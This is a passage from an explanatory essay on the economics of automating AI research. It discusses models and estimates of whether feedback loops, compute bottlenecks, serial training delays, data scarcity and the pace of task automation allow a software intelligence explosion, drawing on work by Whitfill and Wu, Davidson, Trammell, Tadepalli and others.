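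The loop can run before GDP rises, though, because output in this condition can also mean a single AI company's revenue. A better model brings in more customers, and the company uses the revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, and they cite data showing that AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year. Investors who expect future profits still fund much of the companies' spending, so the loop depends on their confidence as well as on sales.

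A single company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't expand unless manufacturers produce more.

### Waiting for factories

Producing more chips takes time because manufacturers have to build and equip factories. AI companies then need data centres and electricity to run the chips. A finished chip design doesn't help research until someone has manufactured and installed the chips.

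Local opposition can add to the wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines what a delay does to the mathematics. In its model, AI labour today depends on how good the technology was some time ago, before the latest improvements reached users. If τ is the length of the delay, technology A follows

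dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t−τ)]^λ,

where c and k are constants.

If τ were zero and r were above one, A would reach infinity on a definite date. Any delay prevents this, because all the AI labour available over the next τ years comes from technology that already exists. That finite amount of labour produces a finite improvement over the period, and the same is true of each later period of τ years.

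Growth can still be very fast. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r during each delay. If r is 1.2, this total doubles about every 11 months with a three-month delay, but takes more than seven years to double with a two-year delay. So the length of the delay matters far more in practice than whether the formula ever reaches infinity.

The proof applies to a single loop in which all the feedback arrives late, and it doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous loop. Real AI development has several delays of different lengths. A company can start using new software within weeks or months, while building a new factory takes years.

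In the six-year scenario, the software loop brings the total to about 1, and the slower loops through chips and the economy add another 0.33. If r for software is about 1, software progress could remain fast, but it would not keep accelerating until the slower loops took effect. If r is closer to the 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, software could keep accelerating without those loops, provided AI does nearly all the research and a fixed stock of chips can run enough experiments.

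## Can plentiful AI researchers make up for scarce compute and slow experiments?

Automating AI research would give a laboratory far more researchers, but no more chips for their experiments. How much the extra researchers could achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily research labour can replace computing power.

### How high is the ceiling?

In the CES function, let the first input be compute for experiments, with a as its share of research costs, and let the second be labour. When σ is below one, the function raises each input to a negative power, so the labour term shrinks to nothing as labour becomes unlimited. Compute then sets the limit, and research effort can rise to at most

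(1/a)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level. If compute takes half of all research costs, more labour has these effects:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, research effort is nearly the same whether σ is 0.8 or 1, although it has a ceiling, 16 times its starting level, only when σ is 0.8. A laboratory that has only recently started using AI workers therefore can't tell from its own progress how soon compute will hold it back.

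The ceiling is lower if compute takes a larger share of costs. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds for leading AI companies, which cuts the ceilings to 1.5, 5 and 38 for the three values of σ below one. These ceilings apply to research effort, and progress speeds up by less. With the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.6, 16 times the effort makes progress only about five times faster.

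Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for a software intelligence explosion once AI can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above one, the usual condition applies, that r (the returns to research) must be above one. If σ is exactly one, r·(1 − a) must be above one, where a is compute's share of costs. That means r must be above 2 when compute takes half of costs and above 3 when it takes two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill note that this adjustment would push all their central estimates below the threshold. With compute at two-thirds of costs, for example, the estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63.

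If σ is below one, an explosion on fixed compute requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

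The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper while wages rose, and the laboratories shifted towards compute so heavily that wages fell as a share of spending.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive even as each computation became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments. With this measure, σ is estimated at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

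The falling wage share therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs compute in general or experiments at frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
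| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. But a different calculation of compute prices lowered the baseline to 0.89, and any value below one brings back a ceiling. At 0.89, the ceiling is about 330 if compute makes up half of costs and about 30 if it makes up two-thirds.

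The weakest part of the data is the compute used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in the same year suggests a ratio closer to nine to one. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but it could distort them badly if the true ratio changed. The frontier version is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. The constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model seems to fit the data so closely.

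The staff numbers also don't separate researchers from salespeople, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method assumes that laboratories could buy as much compute as they wanted at the market price. If they couldn't, the price understates what compute was worth to them. Distorted prices can therefore bias an estimate of σ as well as a Domar weight.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues still called the evidence inconclusive in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the limited data suggest software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor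 in 11 interviews. Some of the researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

More historical data may not help much, since laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill would rather give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they invent. They also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. But a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by varying AI labour instead of human labour in such experiments.

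### Getting more out of each experiment

Economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is below one in most industries. A study of US manufacturing found a σ of 0.7, which implies that increasing one input alone could raise output at most about fivefold if the two inputs have equal shares. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research.

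Many estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also cover only a short period. Over longer periods, firms redesign their production around whatever has become plentiful, and estimates of σ move closer to one. Redesigning a factory can take years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

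The figures also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

Better researchers could get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and making the code more efficient. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to train an experimental model of a given ability. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, research effort would double whatever the value of σ. An explosion would then require only that r be above one.

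One objection is that researchers need experiments close to the frontier, which advances as algorithms improve. An experiment that is informative about the next model may therefore still take the same fraction of a laboratory's chips. Davidson answers that, by this argument, progress should already have slowed. Frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so progress has kept its pace even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago.

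A commenter on his post objected that an individual company may have kept its number of such experiments steady. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million could still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run.

Another commenter used history to argue against a low σ. The CES function treats its inputs symmetrically, so a low σ means that neither labour nor compute can do much without more of the other, however plentiful it is. But compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. With a low σ, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson found this argument persuasive for compute in general, but it is weaker for near-frontier experiments,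 because their number has changed much less.

The same commenter proposed imagining a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median researcher. That company would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if improving researchers up to OpenAI's current level helped so much, but improving them further hardly helped. A defender of the ceiling could respond that the slow researchers would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more. Davidson mentions this response but doubts it, since even slow researchers could use spare chips for automated searches.

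He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. But compute could matter fairly early even in his preferred range. If σ is 0.83 and compute makes up half of costs, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 10-fold, compared with 32-fold if σ is one.

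### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Davidson's case relies heavily on small experiments being a good guide to large ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a multiplier, x. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as one at full scale, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether an explosion can happen. To overcome a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would have to keep raising x by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

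*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think this will be hard. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend implies that the transformer is about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, and that even an early version of the transformer is 352 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

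They found a similar pattern in a change to how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. This change gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets but much less for small models. In the revised version of the paper, these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. (An earlier version put the total gain at 6,930-fold.) For small models, all the innovations they considered give a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

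The usual estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore be a poor guide to progress on fixed compute. If developers invented nothing new and only trained larger versions of today's best transformers each year, their algorithms would still seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM.

Scarce compute also makes better algorithms harder to discover. A researcher who tested the transformer only on a small compute budget would have found a useful improvement, but could easily have missed how important it was. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a shortage of compute could stop researchers from finding them at all.

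The largest models in the main comparison had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25 per cent, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that tuning LSTMs more thoroughly might narrow the gap.

However, the method Gundlach and colleagues used gives Davidson's side some support. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by training small models of several sizes and comparing the trends, and automated researchers could test new ideas the same way. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had succeeded. Picking out the next transformer from thousands of candidates, all with uncertain trends, is much harder.

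### Steps that have to happen in order

Even unlimited chips wouldn't remove every delay, because some steps in research have to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, each building on what they learned in the one before. The standard growth models leave out this constraint, so in them enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes.

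The parallelisation exponent λ doesn't capture this, because it gives every doubling of research effort the same benefit. Trammell instead proposes a limit on how much effort researchers can usefully apply at one time:

effective research effort = the smaller of R and P.

R is the research effort available, and P is the most that current tools, which he calls parallelisation technology, can absorb. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example of these tools. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be another, because it would let engineers test many changes at once.

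What happens after automation depends on how fast P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the limit makes no difference, and the usual condition on r applies.
- If P grows more slowly than that, but faster than research gets harder, progress still accelerates, though more gradually.
- If P grows just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

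Jones's rule shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles R but multiplies P by 2^p. Once P is the limit, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λp−β), so it keeps rising only if p·r is above one. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and the results are:

| p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 7% less |
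| 0.9 | 3% less |
| 0.83 | The same |
| 0.7 | 6% more |

An r of 1.2 is therefore no longer enough by itself for an explosion. If r is 1.89, p only has to exceed 0.53. Trammell points out that historical estimates of r are still informative, because an explosion is impossible in his model if r is below one. But researchers have barely studied how fast P grows. Trammell thinks it has usually grown quickly enough in the past for a shortage of research effort to be the more important limit.

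P could jump when AI takes over research, because new copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of education. But they also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied. The limit also applies more to the number of researchers than to their quality, since a smarter researcher might find in two rounds of experiments what now takes ten.

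*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a milder version of the idea, also due to Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers might start with the work that is easiest to divide, so each further doubling would help less than the last.

To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work, and researchers could measure how far better coordination tools raise that size. The time needs to be fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out. METR's earlier test with a single agent couldn't separate the two causes of slowing progress, because the agent kept working on a problem that was getting harder.

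### Waiting for training runs

A training run is a long sequence of small adjustments to a model's parameters, each starting from the result of the one before. Trammell notes that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but that shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row. Each takes two days to run, and researchers then spend two days interpreting the result and planning the next one, so the project takes 40 days. AI researchers who think instantly would cut this to 20 days, and a million of them would be no faster unless they found a way to run shorter or fewer experiments.

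A better model can't help with research until its final training run ends. If the run takes three months and the number of chips is fixed, doubling training efficiency lets the laboratory train either a better model in three months or an equally good one in about six weeks. After ten doublings, it could reproduce the original model in around two hours, if engineers could compress the sequence of steps that far. The laboratory can therefore shorten training, but it has to give up some gains in capability to do so.

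The calculation in the previous section implies that a three-month delay would still allow very fast progress. A laboratory can also make some improvements without waiting for a new model, by fine-tuning an existing one, making it run faster or coordinating its copies better.

### Data that only use can provide

Models also need data, and more research doesn't necessarily produce the right kind. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly lead to AI that surpasses people at everything, because most skills require practice on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

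Reed starts his argument by noting that AI companies now improve their models by training them on specially built exercises. One supplier describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise to correct a single failure. Reed thinks companies would not need to work so slowly if training on some tasks readily produced skill at all the others.

For most jobs, the material a model would need for practice doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiation, but contains few step-by-step records of people negotiating. Programming is unusual because the code online is the work itself. Greater sample efficiency isn't enough to solve this, because a model that learns from far fewer examples still needs some.

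Reed doubts that AI researchers could simulate the missing data, because they would have no way to check whether a simulation was realistic and would end up improving test scores instead of abilities. He cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Business decisions pose a deeper problem, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose, so AI researchers in a data centre could not work it out in advance, however intelligent they were.

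One reply is that AI could learn on the job, as people do when they start work in an unfamiliar field. Reed answers that researchers can't tell which method of learning is best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. Cunningham and colleagues are more open to the possibility, because they think an AI system designed to do well on narrow tests might still discover a way to learn from few examples while in use, which could extend its progress to other fields.

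They also report an argument that data won't run short because most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better model designs is evidence against this. Neither the argument nor the finding directly addresses Reed's point, since both concern data that companies could already collect.

His argument is weaker for AI research itself. A laboratory produces new data on AI research with every experiment, and Reed accepts that AI companies benefit from being their own customers for coding tools. A shortage of real-world data could therefore limit what the resulting models can do in other fields without stopping the software loop.

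But some of the same difficulty may arise inside the laboratory, because deciding which ideas deserve a large training run takes experience of large training runs. When a commenter raised a similar point, Davidson replied that AI copies can pool what they learn, so if moving the frontier forward takes 1,000 experiments, AI could learn from all of them, while a human expert might see ten. The commenter responded that human colleagues also learn from one another, and that such expertise quickly goes out of date as the frontier moves. Pooling would let AI learn more from each frontier-scale experiment, but the laboratory would still need the chips to run it.

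## How fast must the remaining human tasks be automated?

Scarce chips limit what a growing AI workforce can achieve, and so does the research that AI still can't do, such as judging which of ten promising ideas deserves a large training run. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out how much such tasks hold back everything else.

They divide research into many tasks that complement one another, so σ is below one. People can do all the tasks, and AI can do a share f of them. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at its share but never learns to do anything else. People can then concentrate on the other tasks, and research effort can rise to at most

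(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people would achieve without AI. For the laboratory with free coding, where f was 0.3 and σ was 0.5, this gives the earlier ceiling of 2.04.

| Share of tasks AI performs | Ceiling if σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

A single round of automation, however large, therefore raises research effort only once. After that, growth again depends on the number of human researchers. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers do arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the 1940s, yet economic growth has not sped up.

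The ceiling keeps rising if AI keeps taking over new tasks, because the same people can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. If AI takes over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 11 per cent a year with no new researchers. Aghion and colleagues simulated a whole economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settled at a steady rate, and people still earned about two-thirds of all income even when machines did nearly all the tasks, because the few left to people had become so valuable.

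That is steady growth and not an explosion. For growth to keep accelerating, automation has to speed up as AI improves.

### Keeping up with the AI workforce

Davidson and colleagues calculated that for growth to explode despite bottlenecks, each 1 per cent rise in AI labour relative to human labour must automate at least (1 − σ) per cent of the remaining tasks.

The condition comes from the weights. Let X be AI labour and L human labour. The value of AI's tasks relative to people's tasks is

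[f/(1−f)]^(1/σ) · (X/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

The first factor rises as AI takes over more tasks. The second falls as AI labour becomes more plentiful, and this curvature is why the first-order rule overestimated the gain from faster coding. The two changes cancel if f/(1 − f) rises by (1 − σ) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in X/L. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, f can hardly rise any further in percentage terms, so the human share, 1 − f, has to shrink by about (1 − σ) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in X/L.

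The requirement is easier to meet at first. Take the earlier case of a sector where AI does 13 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5. To keep the weight of AI's tasks at 13 per cent as AI labour grows, AI has to take over tasks at this rate:

| AI labour, compared with the start | Share of tasks AI must perform | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 87% |
| 10 times | 32% | 68% |
| 100 times | 60% | 40% |
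| 1,000 times | 83% | 17% |
| 10,000 times | 94% | 6% |

In the later stages, each tenfold increase has to remove about two-thirds of the remaining human tasks. That share would be about a fifth if σ were 0.9 and nine-tenths if σ were zero.

Aghion and colleagues had derived the same rate for machines in the wider economy. They called it a knife-edge because they were looking for the exact pace that keeps income shares constant. An acceleration doesn't require that exact pace, since automation can also go faster.

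### Tasks that AI never takes over

Suppose people always keep 5 per cent of research tasks, perhaps because the law requires a person to approve certain experiments. The sector in the table could meet the condition until AI labour had grown more than a thousandfold. After that, f would stay at 95 per cent, the weight of AI's tasks would fall, and the feedback would weaken. Growth would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

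The acceleration must therefore end, but progress could become much faster first. With σ at 0.5, research effort could reach 400 times what people achieve alone, and with the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.6 this would make progress up to 36 times as fast. With σ at zero, the same 5 per cent would limit research effort to 20 times what people achieve alone and progress to six times its old pace.

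Aghion and colleagues say that even full automation might leave a bottleneck if some essential step is hard to improve. Their example is power stations, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there is no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how strongly those tasks would hold back progress.

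### More tasks and more workers

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology increases the AI labour that the chips can supply by η per cent (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent (capability).

Each effect raises a different ceiling on research effort R:

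R ≤ L + X, and R ≤ L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The ceiling on the left is the total number of workers, human and artificial. The one on the right is the limit that human-only tasks impose. With σ at 0.5, his formula gives these levels of research effort, compared with what the people would achieve alone:

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
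| 9 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 4.0 | 53 | 91 |
| 900 | 4.0 | 92 | 841 |

The gain is large only when both the share of tasks automated and the amount of AI labour increase. In the 50 per cent column, a hundredfold increase in AI labour achieves almost nothing, because the other half of the work still limits progress. Going from 90 to 99 per cent in the top row achieves nothing, because the same AI workers are spread over more tasks.

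The conditions for a software intelligence explosion follow in three steps:

1. In the long run, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the ceiling on total workers by η per cent and the ceiling from human-only tasks by μ/(1−σ) per cent.
2. Research effort eventually grows at the slower of these two rates.
3. By the ideas production function, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β). It therefore keeps rising only if λ times the slower rate is larger than β.

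Both of these must then hold:

r_E = λη/β > 1 (efficiency), and

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1 (capability).

When η is 1, r_E equals r, the returns to research under full automation. Capability adds a requirement that models of full automation leave out. The condition of Davidson and colleagues amounts to requiring that r_C be at least r_E, so that human tasks don't weaken the feedback at all. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can still happen with somewhat slower automation than that. If r_E were 1.9 and r_C only 1.3, human tasks would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

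He uses "efficiency" and "capability" differently from their everyday meanings. If a model starts writing better code for the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency, since AI could already do the task. Capability increases only when AI becomes able to do a task it couldn't do before.

### Inferring the automated share from task lengths

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has come closest. It sorted its model development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the rate of automation from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the longest horizon of any model has doubled about every 131 days.

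He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. To find how quickly that fraction rises, he assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Very long tasks are rarer when k is larger.

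METR timed skilled people on 96 of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Tadepalli fitted the curve to the tasks that took them more than four hours and found a k of 1.31. With that k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work (1 − 2^(−1.31)).

Not all of that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to larger training runs. Dividing by the growth of research staff turns a yearly rate into a return on research, as in the estimates of r. With yearly growth rates in logarithms and σ at 0.61, a value from the GATE model of AI and growth, the result is

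r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. For efficiency, the calculation is

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly, since an r_E about 6 per cent lower would prevent an explosion. The gap between the two figures also means that AI is taking over tasks about three times as fast as Davidson and colleagues' condition requires. When Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations.

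### How well the calibration holds up

The estimate of k depends on very little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. Taken literally, the fitted curve puts less than 1 per cent of research hours in tasks that would take a person more than a month of full-time work. That seems low for a field where projects often last longer. People can divide a long project into short tasks, but dividing it is itself work that requires judgement. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

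Changing the inputs shows how much depends on them:

| Change to the calculation | r_C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Curve fitted to tasks over two hours (k = 0.73) | 1.9 |
| Curve fitted to tasks over one hour (k = 0.52) | 1.4 |
| Programmers' work on their own projects (k = 1.87) | 4.9 |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 1.3 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.5 |

The condition still holds under any one of these changes, but it fails if long tasks are common and tasks are also perfect complements. Tadepalli says no one has estimated σ for people and AI in research. He borrows a value from models of the whole economy.

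Anthropic's figures allow a rough independent check on the time-horizon method. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The rest of the work therefore shrank by a quarter in five months, while the time-horizon method implies about 65 per cent. Putting the slower rate into Tadepalli's formula gives an r_C of about 1, which would make capability as close to the threshold as efficiency.

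This check probably underestimates what AI can do. A company may keep people on a task for months after a model becomes able to do it, and a rise from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months suggests that the process hasn't reached full speed. But work that people still do is a bottleneck even if AI could do it, so the lower figure may be a better guide to the present.

The efficiency figure also depends on judgement. The most direct evidence is the falling cost of running open models at a fixed test score, which alone would give an r_E of about 1.36. Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates from training, one of which is close to zero. He also acknowledges that the periods don't match, because the cost data cover 2024 and 2025 while the staff data mostly start in late 2022.

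A larger problem is that the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, since X stands only for AI workers. An r_E of 1.07 is far below the threshold of 2 that Whitfill and Wu derive when experiments account for half of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one. The omission would matter much less if better algorithms also let the same chips run more useful experiments, as Davidson argues. Tadepalli describes his work as a theory of what AI labour can contribute to an explosion, and says it doesn't cover all the roles of compute.

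The model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks, however small. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer matter, and an explosion would depend only on r_E.

### Low apples and high apples

In all these models, every advance needs some of every kind of task. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that AI can make some discoveries by itself and can't make others at all. It compares research to an orchard where people can reach every apple and robots, which are cheap and quick, can reach only the low ones.

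Let q be the share of apples within the robots' reach, and let p and a measure how much searching people and robots have done. Then

apples remaining = q · e^(−p−a) + (1−q) · e^(−p).

Suppose q is 0.4. Robots working alone on a full tree will leave at least 60 per cent of the apples, however many robots there are. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, robots can reduce the share left on the tree from 50 to 30 per cent, but adding more robots won't reduce it further. Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent may be worth a week of a person's work, but that adding a second does not add another week.

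A laboratory should therefore use AI until the easy improvements run out and then go back to paying people. Each new model brings a jump in progress, after which people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. If AI instead makes people more productive or replaces them entirely, the rate of progress rises and stays higher.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from problems that people had already worked on heavily. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21 per cent. Two AI contributions, which replaced slow code with faster standard operations, saved about 1 per cent each. METR's agent showed the same pattern in a similar contest, where it soon ran short of improvements.

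Those examples date from early 2026 or before, and AI can do more now. Chan and colleagues report that AI has found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and that in some situations it predicts better than they do which research ideas will work. They also report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

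To model self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the reach of each generation of robots depend on how many apples people and robots have picked so far. Suppose each extra apple makes the next robot b centimetres taller, and the next centimetre of tree holds d apples. Progress sustains itself without people if b·d is above one, because a robot one centimetre taller than the last then picks enough new apples to make its successor more than one centimetre taller still.

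The feedback loop therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current model's reach. If the next important ideas are much harder than the last ones, the loop could stall even if AI has taken over most of the day-to-day work. In a note, two METR researchers (2026) call the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

The model ignores robots' efficiency, because it assumes they are so plentiful that efficiency doesn't matter, and it ignores experiments' need for scarce compute. It also leaves out AI that helps people reach the high apples and human discoveries that create new low ones. Both would make progress smoother and faster than a series of jumps. Frequent AI model releases could also make separate jumps look like a continuous acceleration.

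### The gain before any feedback

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster research would become as soon as AI took over part of it, before any feedback. In his main example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which already perform half the tasks, and σ is 0.5. He then makes the machines infinitely productive. The speed-up depends on how many of the tasks that people now do AI also takes over:

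| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration of research is therefore out of reach until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely productive at the tasks it does. Beyond that point, the productivity required falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60 per cent of the human tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive. At 80 per cent, ten times as productive is enough.

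Benjamin Jones has some evidence for setting σ at 0.5. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied how the output of research teams depends on their members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found a value near 0.5 in the typical field. But their estimate measures how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, which may be a poor guide to how far plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. Jones adds that a computer can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. That example supports a low σ, but it concerns a tool that automated only one task.

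He holds the stock of knowledge fixed, so his figures cover only the immediate speed-up. In most fields he expects the later effect on growth to be smaller, because ideas get harder to find. AI research could differ because faster progress there can also produce AI that automates more of the tasks.

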